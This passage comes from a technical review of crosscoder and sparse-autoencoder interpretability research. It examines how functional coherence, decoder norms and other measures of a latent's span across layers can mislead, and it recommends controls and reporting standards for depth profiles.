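Neither shared weights nor masking was enough alone, since functional coherence stayed near 2 with either one. Demou and colleagues explain that in a standard crosscoder, masking can adjust a latent's weights only at layers the latent already reads. The calculation above doesn't explain this limit, because reading another layer would reduce the error, but BatchTopK may explain it. If a latent reads a single layer and masking hides that layer, the latent doesn't activate, gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, and can't learn from that token to read another layer. Shared weights would avoid this problem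 because updates to other latents also change its encoder vectors.

Average norm coherence stayed above 7 in all these variants, so someone who looked only at decoder norms would miss a doubling of functional coherence.

### Whether wider reading makes better latents

Demou and colleagues also tested how well the latents identify known categories. For each of six classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language or topic, they picked the single latent that best separated the classes on training examples and scored it on new ones. The scores are F1, which combines the share of correct detections with the share of cases found, averaged over the tasks:

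| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder does badly on three of the four models, which supports the team's view that something is wrong with its latents, but the problem doesn't seem to be that they read too few layers. On Pythia-410M, the unmasked fmxcoder has about the same functional coherence as the standard crosscoder but scores 27 points higher. Masking doubles the coherence but lowers the score by 6 points. The improvement must come from the shared weights, and reading more layers removes some of it.

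Reconstruction follows a similar pattern. The unmasked fmxcoder had 29% to 50% less squared error than the standard crosscoder on three of the four models. On the fourth, Pythia-410M, the error fell from 0.05 to 0.03 in rounded figures. Masking added little error. In the team's test on Pythia-410M, raising $p$ to 0.1 increased the error by about 5%.

The team also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each latent's top tokens shared a meaning or a surface pattern. The masked fmxcoder had 3 to 13 times as many latents with a shared meaning as the standard crosscoder. On Pythia-410M it had 1,324, compared with 128. However, GPT-4o-mini could place only 3,312 of the standard crosscoder's latents in either category, compared with 10,398 of the fmxcoder's. Among the latents it could classify, 13% of the fmxcoder's had a shared meaning, compared with 4% of the standard crosscoder's, so the share was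 about three times as high while the count was about ten times as high. The difference in shares was larger on Gemma, at 44% compared with 6%.

This comparison doesn't include the unmasked fmxcoder, so it can't separate the effect of masking from that of shared weights. The authors also note that the judge doesn't always reliably distinguish meaning from grammar.

### Why one or two layers may be enough

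If a concept persists through eight layers, an encoder can detect it from any one of them. Reading several layers helps only when averaging across them reduces noise from unrelated activity along the encoder's direction, making the estimate of the concept's strength more accurate. The more similar this noise is across layers, the less averaging helps.

The following figures are an idealised illustration. A concept is equally strong at eight layers, and every layer has the same small amount of noise. The noise at neighbouring layers has correlation $\rho$, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, so with $\rho$ at 0.95 it is 0.90 two layers apart and 0.70 between the first and last layers. The middle columns give the variance of the noise that remains, relative to reading one layer:

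| Correlation between neighbours | First and last layers only | Best use of all eight | Functional coherence of the best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.3 |

When the noise is independent across layers, the best encoder reads all eight layers equally. When the noise has a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$, the six middle layers add almost nothing to what the first and last already provide. The best encoder then gives each middle layer a twentieth of the weight it gives an end layer, and its functional coherence is $2 + 6(1-\rho)$, or 2.3. An encoder that reads a single layer has only slightly more noise than this one.

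So a well-trained crosscoder might show a functional coherence of about 2 for a concept that is equally present at every layer. If this explains the results on Pythia-410M, many latents should read mainly the first and last of the eight layers. The average coherence can't confirm this, because it doesn't show which layers the sensitivity came from.

#### How similar neighbouring layers are

Neighbouring layers have very similar activations in many models. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between successive later layers, such as layers 23 to 28 in one case, and classifies these layers as idle because they seem to add little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* finds that the similarity is often close to 1 in the Llama and Qwen models it examines, and attributes this to anisotropy. Anisotropy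 makes the similarities harder to interpret, because a large vector common to every token would make two layers look alike even if the concepts in them were different.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* partly avoids this by first subtracting each layer's average activation. Activations at adjacent layers were still relatively similar after the subtraction, and more similar in larger models.

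A few large directions could still dominate the comparison. Delisle and Tan found that, at a middle layer, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2, 96% in Pythia-1.4B and 78% in Gemma 2 2B. Demou and colleagues used all three models. Whole activations could therefore be similar across layers even if the signals that a particular latent reads change. The relevant correlation for the table is along a latent's own encoder directions, and none of these studies measured it.

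On a single prompt, most multi-layer SAE latents are active at only one layer, which is some evidence against the redundancy explanation. If each concept stayed in place and kept its direction, the same latent should have been active at several layers. Concepts that change direction between layers could also produce this result, so the authors repeated the experiment after applying a tuned lens, which learns a map from each layer's activations to those of the final layer. Activity on a single prompt then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern was similar. Some concepts may really be confined to a few layers on any one token, in which case a low functional coherence would describe them accurately.

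A latent may read only one layer because other layers carry the same information redundantly, or because the concept is confined to that layer. Training a new encoder on one of the other layers can help distinguish these explanations. The encoder could recover nearly the same activations if the information is redundant, but should do badly if the concept is confined to the layer the latent reads. Functional coherence doesn't distinguish the two cases because it would be 1 in both.

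### What setting a layer to zero does

A crosscoder trained without masking never receives an all-zero activation from a layer during training, so its response to one may have little to do with what it normally gets from that layer.

Suppose only layer 4 has information about a latent's concept, and it contributes 1 to the latent's activation when the concept is present. The average activations of the other seven layers point partly along the latent's encoder vectors, so each adds 1 on every token, and a bias of −7 cancels their total. Setting any one of the eight layers to zero reduces the latent's activation from 1 to 0, so functional coherence is 8, even though seven of the layers have no information about the concept. Replacing each layer with its average activation instead would give a functional coherence of 1, because the contributions of those seven layers would not change.

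The choice of replacement can matter a lot, as Delisle and Tan found in a related test that altered latents' activations instead of their inputs. When they measured importance by setting a latent's activation to zero, only about 5% of GPT-2's 50 most important latents reappeared with another random seed. When they substituted other non-zero values from the same latent, 83% reappeared in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

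#### Latents near the selection threshold

BatchTopK adds another complication, because removing a layer can push a latent below the level it needs to stay active. Take a latent with activation 1, to which one layer contributes 0.3 and seven others contribute 0.1 each. Its functional coherence depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Sensitivity to the strongest layer | Sensitivity to each other layer | Functional coherence |
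|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The encoder weights are the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.75, removing the strongest layer switches the latent off, which makes that layer seem more important than it is. At 0.95, removing any layer switches the latent off, so all eight seem equally important. The threshold can therefore bias functional coherence in either direction, and weakly active latents are the most susceptible to this bias.

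#### Tokens on which the latent is silent

The formula averages over all tokens, including the great majority on which a given latent is inactive. If the latent stays inactive on one of these tokens when a layer is missing, that token adds nothing to any sensitivity, so including it does no harm.

Sensitivity can be inflated if removing a layer activates a latent that was inactive. Demou and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.00000001, so if a latent's activation rises from 0 to 0.5, the relative change is 50 million. One such token among 10 million adds 5 to the sensitivity. If the latent is active on one token in a thousand and removing the layer always deactivates it, all those tokens together add only 0.001. A single token where removing the layer activates the latent could therefore outweigh all the tokens on which it normally fires, and functional coherence would then mostly measure how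 evenly these unusual activations are spread over layers.

Such cases are easy to produce. A latent may be inactive only because one layer contributes negatively to it. And if BatchTopK ranks activations within each batch during the test, it keeps the total number of activations fixed, so other latents replace any that drop out. A fixed threshold would prevent this replacement, but not the problem with negative contributions.

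The paper's description of the calculation doesn't mention excluding tokens on which the latent is inactive. The team may have excluded them in their code, and their example latents look sensible, but the published formula is unreliable without that step. Averaging only over tokens on which the latent is active would fix this.

#### Layers with larger activations

The paper lists no decoder normalisation, and the team apparently trained on unscaled activations. A layer with larger activations contributes more to a latent at the same encoder weight. If a latent has equal encoder weights at eight layers and its concept grows in strength by a constant factor per layer, doubling from the first to the last, functional coherence is 5.8 instead of 8. Growth of this size could explain part of the gap between the two coherence measures, but not a fall to 2.

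### One run of each crosscoder

For their main results, Demou and colleagues trained each variant once, with one sparsity rule and one dictionary width. They list these as limitations, along with using only eight middle layers.

Some findings would probably change more than others if the crosscoder were trained again. Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B with three random seeds. About 73% of all latents reappeared in another run, but only about 3% of the 50 that contributed most to reconstruction did. Scaling the two layers separately made no real difference, but removing each layer's dominant direction raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared to 93%. An average over a whole dictionary, such as a functional coherence of 2, should therefore be fairly stable, while the profiles of the most influential latents could be specific to one run.

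The effect of masking is unlikely to be an accident of one seed, because functional coherence rose steadily with $p$ under both factorizations. It is unknown whether standard crosscoders would still average about 2 with an L1 penalty, a larger dictionary or all of a model's layers. The paper appeared in May 2026, and its abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML contains the same claims. There appears to be no independent replication or published criticism yet.

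## How to measure and report a depth profile

Researchers usually reduce a depth profile to a single number before they compare latents or crosscoders. The choice of number can change the answer fourfold, even when the profile is accurate. If training has distorted the profile, they can try to undo this afterwards and check the result with tests that don't rely on the trained decoder norms.

### Measures of span

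Take a latent with decoder norms (0.05, 0.1, 0.4, 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05) at eight layers. Counting the layers that reach a given fraction of the peak gives 8, 6 or 2, depending on whether the cut-off is 5%, 10% or 50%. Norm coherence, the sum divided by the largest norm, is 2.9. Another option is the participation ratio, which divides the square of the sum by the sum of the squares:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_l n_l\right)^2}{\sum_l n_l^2}$$

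This comes to 4.2 for the example, or 2.7 if the formula uses squared norms. Like norm coherence, it ranges from 1 for a single layer to 8 for an even profile.

The measures also respond differently to the errors described so far. In this idealised illustration, the middle column subtracts 0.1 from every norm, as an L1 penalty with summed norms would. The last column adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.1 at every layer, as an unpenalised decoder might if other concepts often occur alongside the latent.

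| Measure | Original profile | After shrinkage | With accompanying content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers at 5% of the peak or more | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Layers at 10% or more | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Layers at 50% or more | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Norm coherence | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Participation ratio, norms | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Participation ratio, squared norms | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

A count with a low cut-off gives weak layers too much weight, because a layer at 11% of the peak adds as much as the peak itself. Training also distorts this measure the most. Norm coherence weights each layer in proportion to its norm, but depends heavily on the peak. The participation ratio is less sensitive to the peak because it divides the sum of the norms by a weighted average of them instead of by the largest one, so it is never smaller than norm coherence. Squaring the norms gives a layer at 10% of the peak only 1% of the peak's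 weight.

The squared version and the 50% count barely change across the table, but only because they nearly ignore weak layers. They are suitable for measuring where most of a latent's contribution lies, but not for measuring where a concept is present at all.

None of these measures uses the order of the layers. A latent that writes only to layers 1 and 8 scores 2 on all of them, the same as one that writes only to layers 4 and 5. Reporting the lowest and highest layers above the cut-off would distinguish them.

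The result also depends on where the crosscoder takes its activations. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on one layer of a model at 32 training checkpoints. It defined a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints where its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, a cut-off needed because the crosscoder design leaves small positive norms even where a feature is inactive. Twenty of the checkpoints come from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, so a feature that exists from step 14,000 to the end covers 90% of training but only 12 of the 32 checkpoints. A crosscoder that samples some parts of a network more densely than others would distort depth in the same way.

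### Refitting the decoder without a penalty

One way to correct a profile is to keep the trained latents' activations and fit the decoder again by ordinary least squares. For each layer $l$, this means finding the vectors and bias that minimise

$$\sum_x \Big\| a^l(x) - b^l - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\,l} \Big\|^2$$

with every $f_i(x)$ fixed. In the earlier five-layer illustration, the latent's activation was correct, so refitting would recover the original strengths exactly, including those of the two layers that the L1 penalty removed.

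The fit has to include all latents at once, because the decoder of a latent refitted alone would also fit what other latents represent on the same tokens. All layers share the same latent activations, so one covariance matrix works for every layer. For 16,384 latents, that matrix takes about a gigabyte in single precision. Much larger dictionaries would need gradient descent on the decoder with λ set to zero, similar to how Wright and Sharkey retrained the decoders of single-layer SAEs.

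Refitting can't restore information that the activations have lost, so if the penalty stopped a latent from firing on a concept's weakest occurrences, the new decoder still describes only the strong ones. Refitting also removes any protection that L1 gave against accompanying content, so a refitted profile has the same weakness as a BatchTopK one.

Splitting by layer gives a more confusing result. Suppose one latent covers a concept at layers 1 to 4, another covers it at layers 5 to 8, and the two have identical activations. Infinitely many decoders then fit equally well. Software that picks the one with the smallest norms will give each latent half the concept's strength at all eight layers. Both spans double, even though neither latent had any shrinkage. Before interpreting a large change, a researcher should check whether another latent has nearly the same activations.

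Random error lengthens a latent's refitted decoder vectors, and the effect is largest for rare latents. Suppose the crosscoder's remaining error at a layer has a typical length of 1, and a latent fires with activation 1 on 100 tokens. Even if the latent's concept is absent from that layer, its refitted vector there will have a length of about 0.1. With 10,000 tokens, the length falls to about 0.01. Fitting the decoder separately on two halves of the text largely solves this problem. The dot product of the latent's two vectors at a layer estimates the squared norm there, because the errors in the two fits are independent and cancel on average.

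For a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, refitting should change little, because training never penalised the norms. A large change would suggest that training stopped before the decoder converged, perhaps leaving rare latents close to their starting values.

### Latent scaling across layers

A refitted decoder shows what a latent adds beyond the other latents. Latent scaling instead tests how well the latent alone explains a set of activations, including any part that other latents already reconstruct. Minder and colleagues used a latent's chat decoder vector to look for its concept in the base model. The simplest version for layers would take the decoder vector from the latent's peak layer, find the multiplier that best fits it to the activations at each layer, and divide each multiplier by the one at the peak.

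Drift makes this version miss concepts. If a concept keeps its strength but its direction turns by 15 degrees at each layer, its successive ratios would be 1, 0.97, 0.87, 0.71, 0.5, 0.26 and 0, so it would look like a feature that fades away over six layers.

A better test lets every layer have its own vector, estimated from how the layer's activation varies with the latent's:

$$v_i^{\,l} = \frac{\sum_x \big(f_i(x) - \bar f_i\big)\, a^l(x)}{\sum_x \big(f_i(x) - \bar f_i\big)^2}$$

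Here $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average activation. The length of $v_i^{\,l}$ doesn't depend on the direction at any other layer, but the vector absorbs whatever else accompanies the latent. An idealised comparison shows what each version would find at one layer, for a rare latent whose concept has strength 1 at its peak:

| What the layer contains when the latent is active | Borrowed direction | Free vector | Share of variance explained |
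|---|---|---|---|
| The concept, strength 1, same direction | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The concept, strength 1, turned by 60 degrees | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| The concept, strength 0.5, turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Another perpendicular concept, strength 1, half of the time | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

The last column distinguishes the bottom two rows, which neither length does. It gives the percentage of variance along the free vector that the latent's activation explains on held-out text. A real layer has other activity along the same direction, so even a concept that is always present would score below 100%.

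A low share doesn't prove that the vector belongs to another concept, because the latent's own concept may be present at that layer on only half of the tokens. Similarly, Minder and colleagues note that they can't tell a new concept from an old one that has begun to occur in different contexts.

As in the original test, fitting the free vector twice at a layer, once to the other latents' reconstruction and once to the remainder, helps distinguish latent decoupling from shrinkage.

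### Testing presence with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To test whether a concept is present at a given layer, a researcher can train a probe on that layer's activations to predict whether the concept applies to a token, then score it on new text. Each layer's probe can use any direction, so the test still works if the concept's direction drifts between layers.

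Ge and colleagues ran the closest published check of decoder norms against probes. For each feature in a crosscoder with 6,144 latents, they trained a linear probe at every checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. Probe error was lower at checkpoints where the decoder norm was higher, with a mean correlation of −0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across features. Decoder norms can therefore closely track how well a linear probe can detect a concept, at least across checkpoints.

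This check can miss the errors that matter here. A strong correlation may come mostly from the contrast between checkpoints before and after a feature forms, even if some low norms are wrong. The labels also came from the crosscoder. If its encoder relies much more on a few checkpoints than on others, probes on those checkpoints have an advantage because they are predicting labels computed largely from their own input. Labels taken directly from the text, such as whether a token is a digit, would avoid this circularity.

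Ge and colleagues also tested the smallest of their dictionaries, where splitting was least common. If a concept is split across several latents that represent it at different checkpoints, a probe could detect the concept at a checkpoint where one of those latents has almost no norm. The correlation might therefore be weaker in a larger dictionary.

A probe's accuracy depends on noise as well as strength. Suppose the noise along a concept's direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the concept applies to half of the test tokens. A threshold halfway between the averages for tokens with and without the concept gives an error rate of 16% at strength 0.2, 2.3% at 0.4 and 0.003% at 0.8. Halving the strength from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, so accuracy shouldn't replace the profile as a measure of strength.

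A successful probe shows that a concept can be recovered from a layer, but the probe, like latent scaling, may be detecting only the inputs that a later layer uses to compute the concept. Accuracy is also a poor score for rare concepts. If a concept applies to one token in a thousand, a classifier that always predicts "no" is right 99.9% of the time.

### Testing whether the network uses a latent

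A researcher can test whether the network uses a latent at a given layer by subtracting the latent's contribution there, $f_i d_i^{\,l}$, and running the rest of the network. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions measures the effect. Functional coherence instead alters the crosscoder's input and leaves the network's computation unchanged.

Ablation can overstate how many layers use a concept, because the residual stream carries the concept forward. Suppose a concept enters the stream at layer 3 and stays there unchanged, but only layer 9 reads it. Subtracting its vector from the input to any layer from 4 to 9 has the same effect on the output, so all six layers appear to use it. Removing the vector only from what one layer's modules read, while leaving it in the stream, would isolate layer 9.

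Subtraction also fails when a penalty has reduced the decoder norm to zero at a layer, which is where a false absence is most likely. There is nothing to subtract, so the test shows no effect whether or not the concept matters there. In such cases, the refitted or free vector should replace the trained one, though ablating it may also remove content that accompanies the concept.

Subtracting one latent's contribution from the real activation is usually safer than replacing the whole activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measured how much of a small model's performance remained after reconstruction, with no features removed. This "fidelity" fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. With full replacement at the last layer, reconstruction error would disturb the model much more than removing one latent would.

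But those fidelities aren't directly comparable, because the paper measures each one relative to the increase in loss from removing the MLP at the same layer. Suppose reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.05 at each of two layers. If removing the MLP raises the loss by 1 at one layer and 0.06 at the other, the fidelities are 0.95 and 0.17. Comparisons across layers should therefore include the absolute change in loss.

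Even a clean ablation shows only that a latent contributes, not that it is sufficient. Ge and colleagues tested latents on a task where a model must identify who received an object. Removing the most important latents badly reduced performance, but keeping only those latents didn't restore it. Finding no effect is also inconclusive, because later layers may recompute the same information or the test prompts may not need it.

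### Controls for the training run

#### Seeds, sparsity and width

A profile from one training run may not recur in another, so researchers should train several crosscoders with different random seeds and compare matching latents. Matching by decoder direction alone may not be enough, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the network's output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so matches at different depths may not be equally reliable.

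Sweeping λ can show how much the penalty has reduced each layer's norm. In the one-latent calculation, each norm falls linearly as λ rises. A layer with true strength 0.2 gets norms of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 when λ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and extending the line back to λ = 0 gives 0.2. Real latents interact, so the line may bend. Starting every run from the same trained crosscoder would make it easier to track a latent across the sweep.

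Dictionary size needs its own sweep, with L0 held constant, because a crosscoder sweep that changes both will mix their effects. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates the effect of sparsity in single-layer SAEs. In one set of dictionaries, 73% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 latents and 32 active at a time persisted in larger dictionaries. Replacing this SAE with one of the same size but 128 active latents lowered the share to 59%. Although the two SAEs differed only in sparsity, just 72% of their features matched.

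Ge and colleagues provide the best evidence that a wider dictionary can split a feature. They found three latents that respond to long passages of repeated text, each during a separate period of the model's training. They then searched for similar decoder vectors in dictionaries with 6,144 to 98,304 latents. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented the concept at each checkpoint, but larger dictionaries used more latents to cover the whole period.

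The sparsity penalty that Ge and colleagues use should allow a strong latent to split into several that cover successive periods of training. It applies a tanh function to each pair of a latent and a checkpoint separately, so it comes close to counting pairs, and such a split hardly changes the total. They call this splitting rare and observed it mainly in latents that fire often, which may have developed slightly different activation patterns during training. Searching for the same kind of splitting across layers would show whether it accounts for a narrower average span.

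#### Shuffled activations and untrained networks

Training can produce wide crosscoder latents even if no concept spans two layers. To measure this effect, a researcher can shuffle the tokens separately at each layer and train an otherwise identical crosscoder. Shuffling preserves each layer's distribution of activations but removes the relationship between layers, so any width that remains comes from training. If Demou and colleagues' crosscoders still had an average norm coherence above 7 when trained on shuffled activations, the even profiles of the original crosscoders would not be evidence about the network.

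A full shuffle also removes ordinary co-occurrence, so it can't detect the merging of different concepts that appear together. A more limited shuffle would swap activations only between occurrences of the same word. Any width that remained would come from the word's identity or from training, not from the word's context.

An untrained network is another useful baseline. Ge and colleagues found features that existed in randomly initialised models, including most of those in the first two layers of Pythia-160M. A residual stream can carry information about a token's identity forward even without training, so some wide latents may reflect only this carried information.

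#### Planted concepts

The most direct control would use artificial activations whose concepts span a known number of layers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial activations for one layer, with 16,384 known directions that overlap, form hierarchies and occur together. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses them for two models, with 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions. Some concepts exist in only one model, and a transformation gives the shared ones different directions in each model. No published crosscoder test appears to use concepts with a known span across layers.

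Such a test could assign every concept a starting layer, an ending layer and a strength at each layer in between. It should include cases for each known error: concepts that are weak at the ends of their span, concepts that occur on different tokens at different depths, pairs of local concepts that often occur together, and concepts whose directions change across layers. Researchers could then compare how much crosscoders trained with each sparsity rule overestimate or underestimate span.

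Existing scores for single-layer SAEs wouldn't be enough. One common score measures how well a latent's activity matches a planted concept. If two latents each cover half of a concept's layers and fire on all the right tokens, both get a perfect score even though each spans only half the layers it should.

Artificial data may also be easier than real activations. As a compromise, a researcher could record a real model's activations and add a vector at layers 5 to 9 on chosen tokens. Adding the vector to the recordings keeps its span known, whereas a vector inserted into the running model would pass on to later layers.

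### Estimates that don't use a crosscoder

If a feature's span comes from the network, other methods should find a similar span. The most common alternative is to train an SAE at each layer and match their latents. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match the latents of neighbouring layers by comparing encoder and decoder weights, without running the model on any text. A feature's span is then the length of its chain of matches.

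Chains of matches between adjacent layers can follow a feature whose direction drifts. A direction that turns by 15 degrees per layer still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its counterpart in the next layer, even after it has become perpendicular to where it began. But a single failed match breaks the chain. If each match succeeds 90% of the time, a feature that persists through 18 layers has only a 17% chance of an unbroken chain. Balagansky and colleagues also found that matching worked best when the SAEs were trained to an intermediate sparsity, and became harder with more than 100 active latents per token.

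*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares automatically generated descriptions of features with similar directions in different layers, to check whether their meanings are also similar. The average similarity between descriptions was 0.68 for the strongest matches and 0.16 for the weakest. Most of the strongest matches were detectors for single names, such as "Cruz" and "Matt", so the result is weaker evidence for matching more abstract features.

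Features can be matched by their activations even if their directions differ. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matches SAE features between training checkpoints if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.5. Across layers, this rule could join different concepts that often occur together. It would match the two concepts in the earlier merging example, which would have a correlation of about 0.89.

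A third approach, described in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, multiplies the decoder weights of one layer's dictionary by the encoder weights of a later layer's to estimate which earlier features would activate each later feature. This can link a feature to the ones it was built from, so a link doesn't mean that the feature itself persisted.

#### Staircase autoencoders

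*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) uses a Staircase SAE, which lets later layers reuse latents from earlier ones. The first layer has one block of latents, and each later layer can use all the earlier blocks plus a new one. Layers share encoder and decoder weights but have separate biases, so each layer can switch off unneeded latents. At each layer, about 55% to 75% of the active features came from earlier blocks, and the rest were new.

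These figures suggest considerable persistence, but later layers also have more old latents available. If a layer used its blocks equally, the share from earlier blocks would be 50% at the second position, 67% at the third, 75% at the fourth and 80% at the fifth. Fillingham and colleagues trained their SAEs on a four-layer model and on GPT-2 small, and the reported range for the four-layer model is close to what equal use would give.

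Later layers help train the earlier blocks, so a latent in the first block may be inactive at layer 1 and represent a concept that appears only at layer 4. When each layer trained only its own block, the design performed worse than ordinary SAEs. Drift can instead make an old concept look new. A latent has the same direction at every layer, so a persistent concept whose direction changes between layers may need a new latent and count as a new feature. The 55% to 75% therefore measures how much of the dictionary the layers share, and it can't be converted into a number of layers per concept.

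Latent scaling could also start from an ordinary SAE. Minder and colleagues suggest trying it with other sparse dictionaries to compare models. To measure depth, a researcher could take a latent from the layer 9 SAE and fit a free vector for it at every other layer. The latent's activation would depend only on layer 9, and no cross-layer penalty would affect the result, but co-occurring concepts would still be a problem.

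### What a published profile should state

- The sparsity rule, its coefficient, how it combines norms across layers, and the resulting L0. Readers need these to judge whether training removed weak layers or favoured wide latents.
- How the authors scaled each layer and which units the profile uses, so that growth of the residual stream doesn't look like a fading feature.
- The dictionary size and the number of seeds, with results for more than one of each. This guards against splitting, merging and profiles that occur in only one run.
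- Each latent's typical contribution and the number of tokens on which it fires, because rescaling can make random error look like a wide profile.
- The full profile and at least two measures of span, including any cut-off, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one choice of number.
- The profile after an unpenalised refit, tested on new text, to reveal layers lost to shrinkage.
- How much the decoder direction changes between layers, since a borrowed direction can miss a concept that has turned.
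- The result of a presence test at layers with little or no decoder norm, to catch false absences.
- Whether the claim concerns where the latent writes, where it reads, where the concept is present or where the network uses it. Evidence for one of these can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.
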